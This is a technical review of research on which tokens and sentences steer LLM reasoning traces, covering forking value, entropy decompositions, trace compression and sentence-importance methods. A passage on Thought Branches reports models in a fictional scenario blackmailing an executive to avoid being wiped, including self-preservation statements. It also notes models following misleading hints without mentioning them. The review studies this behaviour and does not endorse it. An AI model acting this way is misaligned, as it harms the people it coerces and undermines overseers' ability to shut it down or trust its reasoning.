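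Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for these shares, and the figures behind them are uncertain. In the thorough measurement, tokens ranked between 30% and 40% by entropy supply about a fifth of the total in correct responses, but the 95% interval for their average forking value runs from 0.0001 to 0.0016. Even with every other band held fixed, the top 20% could hold anywhere from 47% to 75% of the total across that interval. High-entropy tokens clearly hold far more than a proportional 20%, but their exact share is uncertain.

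The four-token measurement also gives a larger total than the theory predicts. Summed over positions and averaged over all responses, the forking values should equal V₁(1 − V₁), but they come to 2.4 times that for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. The theory does not strictly apply here, because the measurement leaves out some tokens and counts continuations that run out of space as wrong. If the values are too high by the same factor at every rank, the shares are unaffected. The factor may vary, though, since the omitted probability is greatest at the most uncertain positions.

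### Why high-entropy tokens hold more

High-entropy tokens could hold most of the forking value because their alternatives matter more to the answer, or only because the sampler draws those alternatives more often. The two factors make it possible to tell. These are some of the bands from the thorough measurement of correct responses, with κ and ν in thousandths and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Rank by entropy | C | κ | ν |
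|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.869 | 9.45 (6.90 to 12.61) | 8.21 (6.04 to 10.86) |
| 2.5–3.75% | 0.671 | 0.93 (0.38 to 1.53) | 0.62 (0.26 to 1.03) |
| 5–7.5% | 0.563 | 2.56 (1.45 to 3.99) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.23) |
| 15–20% | 0.279 | 1.47 (0.61 to 2.56) | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.71) |
| 30–40% | 0.082 | 7.91 (1.26 to 19.31) | 0.65 (0.10 to 1.63) |
| 60–80% | 0.004 | 0.36 (−0.73 to 1.26) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

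The fork probability falls steadily down the ranking. In the four-token measurement, it roughly halves with every 11% of the ranking in correct responses and every 15.5% in wrong ones. The fork consequence doesn't fall steadily. In correct responses, it averages 0.00156 over ranks 2.5% to 20%, about twice that between 0.5% and 2.5%, and about six times that in the top 0.25%, or roughly two tokens per response. Wrong responses have a similar peak.

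Outside a handful of tokens, higher entropy means that the sampler draws alternatives more often, but not that those alternatives matter more. The peak is real, but it covers so few tokens that it accounts for only about 7% of the forking value.

The evidence for this is good within the top 20% but weak below it. When few draws differ, measuring how much the difference matters requires many continuations. For correct responses, the average consequence below the top 20% is 0.0038 (interval 0.0016 to 0.0073), more than twice the value for ranks 2.5% to 20%. For wrong responses, it is less than half the value for those ranks. Alternatives at confident tokens could therefore matter more than those at higher-entropy tokens, less, or about the same. Zhao and colleagues assume in designing their training method that the consequence is constant across the ranking, and describe this as an approximation.

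The consequences are also small in absolute terms. At a κ of 0.00156, the success probabilities after two different draws have a root-mean-square difference of about 6 percentage points. In the top 0.25%, the difference is about 14 points.

The average forking value in the top 20% of tokens in correct responses is about 0.001, which could mean that every token there has a slight effect or that nearly all of them have none. One position with a forking value of 0.09, like the choice of method in the earlier example, would produce this average if 90 other positions made no difference. In the top 0.25%, about one such position in eleven would produce that group's higher average. The measurements are therefore consistent with most high-entropy tokens being choices of wording.

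### What forking value leaves out

Forking value depends only on whether the answer is correct, so, like the searches for critical and pivotal tokens, it gives no weight to a choice between two equally reliable methods or between two wrong answers. On a problem the model always solves or never solves, V₁(1 − V₁) is zero, so no token in any response can have a forking value.

This follows from choosing correctness as the outcome. The algebra works for any yes-or-no property of a finished response, including "the answer is 12" or "the solution uses geometry". Applying it to every possible answer and adding the results gives a budget of 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is the chance that two independent responses give different answers. This measure would register forks between wrong answers, but Zhao and colleagues needed one tied to the training reward.

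Forking value also depends on the sampling probabilities. Under greedy decoding, C and forking value are both zero at every token. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the odds against the rare mistake in the earlier example from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the success probabilities stayed the same, the forking value would rise from 0.008 to 0.067, even though the network's scores and the effect of the mistake would be unchanged. Forking value therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings, and a low value doesn't mean that replacing the token would have little effect.

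The detailed results come from one base model with fairly short responses. In the four-token measurement, the prompt and response together had to fit within 4,160 tokens, but current reasoning models often write far longer traces. Zhao and colleagues also tested seven other models, with 60 to 120 responses each. The fork probability fell with rank on all of them, which is unsurprising because C and entropy both measure how widely the probability spreads. It fell much more slowly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on the Qwen models.

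Their estimates of the forking value on those models are too noisy to confirm the pattern. On the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.00031 in the top 10% of tokens and 0.00034 between 10% and 40%. If these averages are accurate, the top 10% holds only about a quarter of the total, compared with half on the base model. Wang and colleagues, whose work made high-entropy tokens well known, measured entropy in Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces, not the base model's. It is therefore still unclear from these data whether the forking value is as concentrated in the traces they used.

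### Confident errors

A model can also be nearly certain to make a mistake. Suppose it gives a wrong number a probability of 0.99 and the right number 0.01, then succeeds 10% of the time after the wrong number and 90% after the right one. Before either appears, V is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.108. Writing the wrong number lowers V by only 0.008. Replacing it with the right one would raise the success rate from 10% to 90%, so it's reasonable to say that the wrong number ruins the answer. But it isn't a forking token, because the alternative is too improbable, and its forking value is only 0.006.

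V was already low before the model made this mistake. An earlier token may have led the model into a line of argument where it nearly always makes the mistake, in which case that token was the fork. Or the model may make the mistake on almost every reasoning path, in which case V was low from the start and there was little uncertainty to divide among the tokens. A map of forking values shows where chance determines whether the answer will be right, but it can miss the step where the reasoning is wrong.

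The clearest cases involve no reasoning trace. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) finds that small models often skip the reasoning on multiple-choice questions and write an answer of two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. V is then close to zero before the first token. The paper also describes a half-billion-parameter model that writes "D" with zero entropy, yet gives four different answers in five samples. These can't both be true under the same sampling settings, since a token with a probability of 0.999 would come up almost every time. The discrepancy probably comes from a difference in temperature or prompt, not from uncertainty that token entropy doesn't capture.

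Ko and colleagues' results seem to show that the chance of success can drop sharply at a token the model was confident about. They estimated this chance, V, by running 64 continuations after every token in 1,610 responses by seven models, on problems from GSM1K, MATH500 and AIME 2025. They call a token a "cliff" if the estimated V drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error (in practice, by at least 0.18). They found 709 cliffs. In Qwen3-8B's responses, 47.9% of the cliffs were at what they call deterministic tokens, where the model wrote its most probable token and the entropy was below 0.056 nats.

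Such a token has a probability of more than 99%, so it can't lower the true success probability by more than one percentage point, the same limit that casts doubt on some of Bigelow and colleagues' change points. The measured drops must have another cause, most likely sampling noise. If V is 0.5 both before and after a token, two estimates from 64 continuations each will differ by enough to count as a cliff about once in 300 tokens. Qwen3-8B had 46 deterministic cliffs in 230 responses, and chance alone would produce that many if each response had about 60 tokens with a V near 0.5. When Ko and colleagues raised the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of cliffs on this model fell from 96 to 29.

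Many of the other cliffs are probably genuine. On Llama-3.1-8B, 52.8% of the cliffs fell on uncertain positions where the sampler had drawn a token other than the most probable one, although such draws make up only 4.8% of all tokens. Ko and colleagues also ran new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token in wrong responses. On GSM1K, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of the continuations from before the token and 23% of those from after it. These continuations were independent of the ones used to find the cliffs, so noise in the search can't explain the gap.

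Ko and colleagues conclude that errors shift from unlucky draws to confident choices as models get larger, because the deterministic share rises with size in both the Qwen and Llama families. But false alarms could produce the same trend. If larger models make fewer unlucky draws while the number of false alarms stays about the same, the deterministic share rises without any increase in confident errors.

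*Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), a student's blog post, looks for confident tokens that a stronger model would not have written. It compares Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the stronger Qwen3-8B on over 300,000 tokens of solutions to difficult MATH500 problems. Cui calls a token a "silent error" if the smaller model is confident and the larger one strongly disagrees, and finds such tokens more often in wrong answers. But Cui's score divides the disagreement by the entropy, so very confident tokens can rank near the top even if the disagreement is modest. The highest-scoring tokens also include line breaks, the code that opens a displayed equation, and the words "To" and "First", and two models can disagree about formatting or how to begin a sentence without either being wrong.

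Several studies find that mistakes tend to occur where entropy is high. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning*, examined 50 spikes in uncertainty and found that 39 corresponded to mistakes. They do not give the error rate at confident tokens, so we can't tell what share of all mistakes occur at spikes. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares segments of reasoning and finds that entropy rises sharply in the segment where an error begins and stays higher in the invalid segments that follow. Some of that entropy may be a result of the error, since the model is then continuing from a prefix that no longer makes sense.

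*REWIND* (2026) measured how well entropy distinguishes correct from wrong responses to the 500 MATH500 questions. Entropy averaged 0.177 per token in correct responses and 0.371 in wrong ones. When a random correct response was paired with a random wrong one, the wrong one had the higher average about 75% of the time. Comparing only the highest-entropy token in each response was less reliable, at 68%. Because the wrong response had the lower average in the remaining quarter of pairs, a reader who checked only high-entropy responses would miss many of the mistakes.

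## Is the model uncertain about what to do or only about how to word it?

Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with most high-entropy tokens being choices of wording, but averages over thousands of positions can't show which ones are. Papamichalis and Ruane instead use the next-token probabilities at each position. They divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens (connectives such as "wait" and "so", punctuation, and formatting) and content tokens (everything else). The entropy at each position then splits exactly into uncertainty about whether the next token is scaffold or content, about which scaffold token it would be, and about which content token it would be.

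### Splitting the entropy

The sampler draws the next token in one go, but two draws would give the same result: one to choose between scaffold and content, and another to pick a token from that group. The entropy of a two-stage draw is the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second:

H = H_b(s) + s·H^S + (1 − s)·H^C

Here s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens, and H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. H^S is the entropy among scaffold tokens if one comes next, and H^C is the entropy among content tokens if one comes next. The identity is standard in information theory and holds for any division of the vocabulary into scaffold and content tokens.

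The following two positions, adapted from an example in the paper, have nearly the same entropy for different reasons:

| | Start of a sentence | Middle of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of scaffold, s | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Entropy among scaffold tokens, H^S | 1.386 | 0 |
| Entropy among content tokens, H^C | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| Whether to write scaffold, H_b(s) | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold token, s·H^S | 0.693 | 0 |
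| Which content token, (1 − s)·H^C | 0.04 | 1.313 |
| Total entropy, H | 1.43 | 1.41 |

At the start of the sentence, the model could write any of four equally likely connectives. If it skips the connective, one content token holds over 98% of the remaining probability. In the calculation, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four numbers. Raw entropy is slightly higher at the start of the sentence, even though the content there is almost settled.

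### How much of the entropy comes from connectives?

The main scaffold list contains all punctuation and line breaks, about 70 connectives, and a few formatting words such as "step" and "answer". Papamichalis and Ruane leave out mathematical operators because these do part of the calculation. They call a position scaffold-driven if the combined uncertainty about whether to write scaffold and which scaffold token to write exceeds the uncertainty about content. They count how many of the top 20% of tokens by entropy are at scaffold-driven positions.

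They ran most of the models on reference solutions from GSM8K. In this set-up, called teacher forcing, the model gives its probabilities at each position of an existing text but doesn't write anything. A few models also wrote their own reasoning traces. One was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Models | Text | Scaffold-driven share of the top 20% |
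|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia (older base models) | Reference solutions | 0–3% |
| Qwen2.5 general, code and instruction-tuned models | Reference solutions | 19–24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math models and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reference solutions | 26–41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base and instruction-tuned | Own traces | 33–35% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Own traces | 35–39% |

On the reference solutions, the share rises from 21% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 28% for its mathematical version and 41% for the distilled model. These differences nearly disappear when the models write their own text, so they are weak evidence for an effect of reasoning training. On their own GSM8K traces, all three models tested are between 33% and 35%. About a third is the more relevant figure, since Wang and colleagues also measured entropy in traces that the model wrote itself. The low figures for the oldest models may only reflect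 poor ability at mathematics. GPT-2 has an average entropy of 2.89 nats on the reference solutions, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so uncertainty about the content probably raises its entropy at too many positions for connectives to reach the top 20%.

The other two thirds can include uncertainty about wording, because any token that is not on the list counts as "content", even when the choice is between "the" and "a". Papamichalis and Ruane also tried a wider list that adds 81 function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. With that list, the scaffold-driven share for Pythia-410M, a base model, rose from 0.4% to 28.9%, which is in the range of the mathematical models. In the distilled model's own traces, content fell from 62% of the average entropy to 31%, so whether most of the entropy is about content depends on whether function words count as content.

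The main list of connectives also misclassifies some words that matter to the argument. "Suppose", "assume", "define" and "unless" are among Wang and colleagues' high-entropy tokens but are not on the list, so they count as content, while "let", "check" and "verify" count as scaffold. Even uncertainty about connectives need not be about wording, because H_b(s) includes the choice between writing "wait" and continuing the calculation, which may be a choice between checking a step and trusting it.

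Ranking positions by H^C alone is one way to try to avoid the connectives. In the distilled model's own traces, the top 20% of positions by H^C and the top 20% by total entropy overlap by 57% to 59%. For the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, the overlap is only 16%, below the 20% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from positions where the next token is unlikely to be content. For example, if the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.99 and ten content tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, H^C is 2.30 nats, as high as for ten equally likely tokens, although the total entropy is only 0.08 nats. Weighting H^C by the probability that content comes next, as in the formula, avoids this problem.

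The models measured here have at most three billion parameters. Papamichalis and Ruane also tested the distinction in two preregistered training experiments, with null results.

### Can a connective change the content?

The choice of connective can matter even when there is no uncertainty about content. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example of a model that writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always continues with *a* after "Wait" and *b* after "So". The terms for whether to write scaffold and which content to write are zero at both positions, yet the model is equally likely to reach *a* or *b*. All of the uncertainty is in the choice of connective, so anyone who removed that entropy as mere wording would miss the choice between the two answers.

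To test for this in a real model, they measure how much the choice of connective reveals about the first content token after it. This routing information is a difference between two entropies. One is the entropy of the next content token when the connective is unknown, and the other is its average entropy once the connective is known. In the example, these are 0.693 and 0, so the routing information is 0.693 nats. (The paper writes it as κ_t, but it is unrelated to the fork consequence κ.)

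Researchers inserted different connectives at the same position in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning and let the model continue to the first content token. The connective gave an estimated 0.81 nats of information about that token (interval 0.76 to 0.85), more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss. This is strong evidence that the choice of connective affects the text that follows.

High routing information is much weaker evidence that the connectives change the solution. Words such as "me", "we" and "the" count as content under the main list. If the model tends to write "me" after "let" and "the" after "because", the routing information will be high even if every branch leads to the same equation. The measure can also miss a real effect. If both connectives lead to the same first content token and the branches separate only at the next one, the routing information is zero.

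The size of the 0.81 estimate is also uncertain. With only a few continuations per connective, chance differences between them look like information, and resampling the same data to get an interval does not remove this bias. Papamichalis and Ruane also report that, at scaffold positions, the next content token has an average entropy of 0.60 nats, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.73. Information about a token can't exceed the token's own entropy, so where a connective is almost certain, this entropy should be at least as high as the routing information. Sampling error, different positions or a different weighting of the connectives could explain why it is lower. Still, 0.81 is best treated as a rough figure for one small model.

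Changing the connectives is a more direct test. In *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026), Park and Lei control the logical connectives in a trace to select between reasoning paths. Papamichalis and Ruane cite this intervention as evidence that connectives steer the content. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), Chenlong Wang and colleagues stop models from writing "wait" and similar words. They present this in their title as a gain in efficiency, while Papamichalis and Ruane describe it as a trade-off between length and accuracy.

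These interventions test different parts of the decomposition. Replacing "so" with "however" tests whether it matters which connective the model writes. Suppressing "wait" and its near-synonyms mainly tests whether it matters that the model writes any such word at all. If the ban covers only "wait", the model may write "hmm" and check its work anyway, which would mean that "wait" was a choice of wording. If the ban stops the checking, the word helped the model change course. A ban also applies throughout the trace, so a change in accuracy doesn't show which position caused it.

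Resampling could settle the matter at a single position, because forking value splits in the same way as entropy. Let V_S be the average success probability after a scaffold token and V_C the average after a content token. By the law of total variance:

ν = s(1 − s)(V_S − V_C)² + s·Var_S(V) + (1 − s)·Var_C(V)

The three terms again correspond to whether to write scaffold, which scaffold token to write and which content token to write. For the start of the sentence in the earlier table, suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time after "wait" and 60% after any other token. The forking value is then 0.0098, and about 86% of it comes from the choice among connectives. Papamichalis and Ruane measured probabilities, not success rates, so we can't tell from their results how the forking value divides among the three terms.

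### Planning phrases

A model often states a plan in a whole phrase, such as "let's try a different approach", and most of the words in it are not connectives. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* therefore identifies planning by phrases. The researchers extracted sequences of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings, using a numerical representation of each sequence's meaning. They then counted how many solutions contained at least one sequence from each group and kept the top 20% of groups.

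Every token in the remaining phrases counts as a planning token. All other tokens, including those for formatting and calculations, count as execution tokens. Examples of planning phrases include deduction ("we can use the fact that"), trying another branch ("let's try a different approach") and going back ("but the problem mentions that").

Most planning tokens have high entropy, but they make up less than 10% of the top 30% of tokens by entropy. The second figure depends heavily on how rare planning tokens are, so it shouldn't be read as the share of high-entropy tokens that involve a real decision. Suppose planning tokens make up 4% of a trace and 60% of them are in the top 30%. They then account for 2.4% of all tokens, which is 8% of the high-entropy group. Even if every planning token had high entropy, the share would rise only to 13%.

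In this example, planning tokens are twice as common among high-entropy tokens as in the trace as a whole. So entropy can be a useful sign of planning even if over 90% of high-entropy tokens are something else. If, as reported, more than half of planning tokens are in the top 30% by entropy and they make up less than 10% of that group, then they are less than 6% of all tokens.

The researchers describe their list of phrases as high-precision but not exhaustive, so the true share of planning among high-entropy tokens could be higher. The list misses rare but decisive moves, such as introducing a particular theorem, because they don't appear in enough solutions to qualify. It also misses changes of direction that no phrase signals, such as when the model writes one equation instead of another.

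The method could also include phrases that have little to do with planning. The researchers argue that planning phrases should appear in many solutions but only sparingly within each one. The procedure they describe tests only the first condition, so stock phrases common to most solutions could pass. They checked the list by removing 30% of its phrases at random and found that the training curves kept the same shape. This shows that the curves don't depend on a few phrases, but it can't show whether the list misses whole kinds of planning. It also provides little evidence about the 10% figure, which would fall as the list got shorter.

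The split between planning and execution also doesn't match the split between scaffold and content. In "let's try a different approach", the words "different" and "approach" are content by Papamichalis and Ruane's list, so a choice between trying another method and finishing the current one could show up as uncertainty about content. A "so" between two lines of algebra is scaffold but not planning, unless it is part of a listed planning phrase.

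### Where the model looks

Another way to distinguish between uncertain tokens is to examine how the model uses the earlier text. These models are transformers, which use earlier text through attention. In each layer, several attention heads assign weights to the positions in that text, and these weights control how much information each head takes from each position. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the entropy of these weights, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few positions and high when it is spread over many.

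For most of their analysis, they average the attention weights over all heads in one middle layer of Qwen3-8B-Base. They divide the attention entropy by its maximum for the number of visible positions, because it would otherwise grow with the length of the text. Across 97,995 tokens, attention entropy and next-token entropy had a correlation of only −0.19, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. Attention tends to be slightly more concentrated when the next token is uncertain.

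Combining the measures gives four groups: uncertain and confident tokens, each with either concentrated or diffuse attention. Li and colleagues highlight two of these. An uncertain step may depend on only a few premises, such as two equations that the model could combine in several ways. A predictable transition may draw on evidence from much of the trace, as when a model summarizes a long calculation, so a token can have low entropy and still depend on a great deal of earlier reasoning.

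This doesn't show that attention entropy separates decisions from wording. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not how that information affects the output. Averaging across heads can also hide selective attention, because heads that each focus on a different position look diffuse when combined. Attention can also be concentrated for reasons unrelated to the argument, because heads often put a large weight on the first token or on the marker that opens the reasoning. Researchers would have to resample from tokens in all four groups to find out which one contains the forks.

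### What remains when most of the trace is gone?

Long traces take up memory and slow the model down, so researchers have tried to compress them. If high-entropy tokens or sentences contain the important reasoning, keeping them and deleting the rest should preserve the answer. Some studies recommend this, while others report that keeping the low-entropy parts works better. Few compared their method with deleting parts at random.

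In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma and Qwen3 families. They ranked the sentences of each trace by average entropy, kept between 1% and 90% of the trace and put the kept sentences back in their original order. The model then had to answer from this shortened trace without further reasoning.

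Keeping high-entropy sentences preserved less accuracy than keeping random ones for all six models, both on the 2025 AIME and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Averaged over the compression levels, the difference ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 percentage points of the full-trace accuracy. Keeping low-entropy sentences beat random selection in only two of the twelve comparisons, by 1.1 and 1.6 points. When gpt-oss-20b had half of an AIME trace or less, random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of its full-trace accuracy, high-entropy sentences 60% to 89%, and low-entropy sentences 40% to 79%.

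Selecting single tokens seemed to work better. On mathematics problems, low-entropy tokens preserved more accuracy than random tokens, but the advantage disappeared on other tasks. Candussio and colleagues suspected the reason was numbers, which are often low-entropy because there are few digits to choose from once the context calls for a number. When they excluded numbers from the low-entropy selection, it did worse than random selection on MATH-500. Keeping only the numbers also did poorly at first, but a string of bare digits is hard for a model to interpret.

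To get around that, they had the model process the full trace, saved its internal activations at the tokens to be kept, and inserted them when the model read the shortened trace. Keeping only the numbers, which made up 10% to 20% of the trace, then almost restored full accuracy on AIME problems. Keeping the high-entropy tokens instead gave no comparable improvement. But an activation at a late number can carry information from all the text before it. AIME answers are also whole numbers, so the kept numbers may include the answer.

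Papamichalis and Ruane show how much this kind of copying can matter. In their own compression tests, they removed the final boxed answer, but the traces often stated it elsewhere. They therefore repeated the tests after deleting the last sentence and every other occurrence of the correct answer. These are the accuracies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K when it could read half of each trace:

| Half of the trace kept | Original trace | Answer and last sentence removed |
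|---|---|---|
| Most surprising tokens | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Most surprising content tokens | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Whole trace, for comparison | 75.5% | 41.2% |

Ranking by entropy instead of surprise gave almost the same results on the original traces. Leaving out scaffold tokens raised accuracy on those traces from 20.2% to 52.0%, but most of this gain disappeared once the answer was deleted from the traces, and the selected content tokens then did no better than random ones. When the limit was loosened to three quarters of the trace, the content tokens still beat random tokens, with 35.3% accuracy against 21.5%.

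The deletions remove some reasoning in the last sentence and miss paraphrased answers, so the fall from 75.5% to 41.2% for the whole trace is only a rough estimate of how much the model was copying.

These experiments show that entropy is a poor guide to which parts of a finished trace a model needs to answer. They are less informative about forks, because a token can change the course of the reasoning and then become unnecessary. If "wait" leads a model to find and correct an error, deleting the word afterwards leaves the correction in place. The model seems to need connected text most, since in every test with the answers removed, a random continuous block did better than any method that scored tokens one by one.

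## Do decisions happen at single tokens or over whole sentences?

A token can look like a turning point even when the model returns to its earlier line of reasoning a few words later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trace in which a reasoning model is asked how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. It then writes "Wait, is that always the case?", followed by "I think so", and repeats its answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. "Wait" is among the high-entropy words that Wang and colleagues found, but here it didn't lead the model to change its wrong answer.

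Token-level resampling accounts for such reversals because it measures only where the continuations end up. It is less suited to a choice that takes several tokens to make. For example, a plan to convert the number to decimal could begin with "Alternatively", "Let me" or "Maybe", and the choice may not be settled until several words later.

Over a sentence, as over a whole response, the average squared change in the success probability V equals the average total of the tokens' forking values. One token that moves V up or down by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to this total, and four tokens that each move it by 10 points together add the same amount. Measuring V only before and after the sentence gives the total but doesn't show whether it came from one token or several.

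### Replacing a whole sentence

Bogdan and Macar explain in a shorter post about the paper that they chose sentences because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and because a sentence often makes a single claim.

To test a sentence, the researchers run 100 continuations from just before it, where the model has to write a new sentence, and 100 from just after it. A second model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers keep only the replacements whose similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in their data. They then compare the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

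importance = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a after a replacement sentence, and q(a) is the share after the original sentence. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 30% of the time after a replacement and 80% after the original, the importance is 0.58 nats. If replacing the sentence doesn't change the shares, the importance is zero.

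Because of the filter, this score measures how much a different sentence would matter, not how likely the model is to write one, so it is closer to the fork consequence κ than to forking value.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function.

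Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or go back over earlier work had higher importance than calculations or recalled facts. The same pattern appeared on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same ten problems. Planning and doubt account for 15.5% and 14.0% of the sentences, and calculations for 32.7%. The model also replaced planning and doubting sentences with something different more often than it did calculations. These sentences therefore behave like forks, because the model could easily have written something else and the alternative would have mattered. At the token level, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of drawing a different token did not rise steadily with entropy.

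An older test, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately, gives a different ranking. Calculations rank highest on this test because the model can give an answer only after computing it. But if the model had already chosen a method that leads to the calculation, the important choice came earlier.

In the binary-digits problem, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes to calculate the number's decimal value first. Making the model answer immediately at that point would not reveal the jump, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

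Among the alternatives the researchers list for sentence 13, the model reached the right answer after "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" and a wrong one after "Let me try converting the first few digits to binary". These sentences first differ at the sixth word ("number" or "first"), so a token-level test might find a fork there. But the original sentence 13 begins with "Alternatively" and proposes the same decimal conversion, which suggests that the plan doesn't depend on that token. Each listed outcome comes from a single continuation, so these examples are only illustrative.

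Sentence 13 did not determine the final answer either. The model reached 19 bits in sentence 41, flagged the conflict with its earlier answer and generated about 30 more sentences checking both. The continuations all gave the correct answer only after those checks.

The filter is a weak point of the method. It would probably treat "So the answer is 19 bits" and "So the answer is 20 bits" as similar, because they differ in only one number. It would then discard the kind of replacement that mattered in Bigelow and colleagues' physics example, where the model wrote 9.8 instead of 8.9. This could make calculations look less important than they are. The scores are also noisy. With 100 continuations on each side, a difference in success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and the researchers warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the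 filter.

### Does position explain the scores?

A sentence near the end of a trace can hardly change an answer that is already almost certain, whatever the sentence's function. Some results fit this explanation. Sentences that set up the problem come early and have fairly high importance, while those that state the final answer come late and have the lowest. Bogdan and colleagues leave out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agree, and they plot each type's average importance against its average position, but they don't adjust the scores for position. A better test would compare planning sentences with calculations at similar points in the same trace.

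Position also affects the paper's second measure, which scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from later text, using only attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Early sentences have an advantage because the text soon after them has fewer earlier sentences to attend to. Late sentences have a different advantage because all the text that can attend to them is close by, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

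The researchers' only correction is to ignore attention from the four nearest sentences. They say exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated their results. The attention scores agree only loosely with resampling estimates of a sentence's effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. Self-checking sentences, for example, receive a lot of attention but matter little to the answer, perhaps because most checks confirm what the model already had.

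### When removed content comes back

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its idea, since the model can write something equivalent later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues measure how persistent an idea is by removing it repeatedly. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the match's position. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the idea no longer reappears.

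They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the system that afternoon. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. On all four models, statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Important planning statements were harder to remove.

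The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation sentences scored close to zero (about 0.001 to 0.003), while planning sentences scored higher than the other types. All types had scored about the same with a single replacement. A replacement that the model soon reverses can therefore hide a plan's importance.

However, the new score depends on selecting continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, so this selection could make a planning sentence look decisive even if removing it had no effect. The finding about self-preservation is more secure. If models that mention survival are also more likely to choose blackmail, the selection would exaggerate the importance of those statements, yet they still scored close to zero.

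### Sampled and handwritten sentences

Another way to test a sentence's effect is to insert it into a reasoning trace. *Thought Branches* compares handwritten sentences with ones the model generates at the same point. To get the generated ones, it samples many candidates and keeps those that express the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, and sentences taken from other models or from the same model's other traces also had little effect. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

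The difference is much smaller in the text just after the insertion. The plan changed within the next 128 characters in 64.7% of cases after a handwritten sentence and 67.4% after a sampled one. Handwritten sentences often seem to have diverted the model only briefly, although some of these plans would have changed without any insertion.

The greater effect of sampled sentences must come from their content and how well they fit the context, because the network works only from the text. The same words in the same place would have the same effect if a person had typed them. The model-generated sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, whereas a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere and is easier to ignore.

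Mathematics is a partial exception. On MATH problems, 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of sampled ones had no apparent effect on how the models continued. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Most research on high-entropy tokens uses mathematics, so the warning against handwritten text may matter less for that work. The warning still supports the usual practice of testing only alternatives that are probable under the model.

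### Choices spread over many sentences

Some influences have no clear turning point even at the level of sentences. *Thought Branches* gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, the researchers chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

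The share of hinted answers had to rise along the trace, because the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, but it usually rose gradually rather than at one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model saw a hint. A search for the largest fork in such a trace would find only a small part of the hint's effect.

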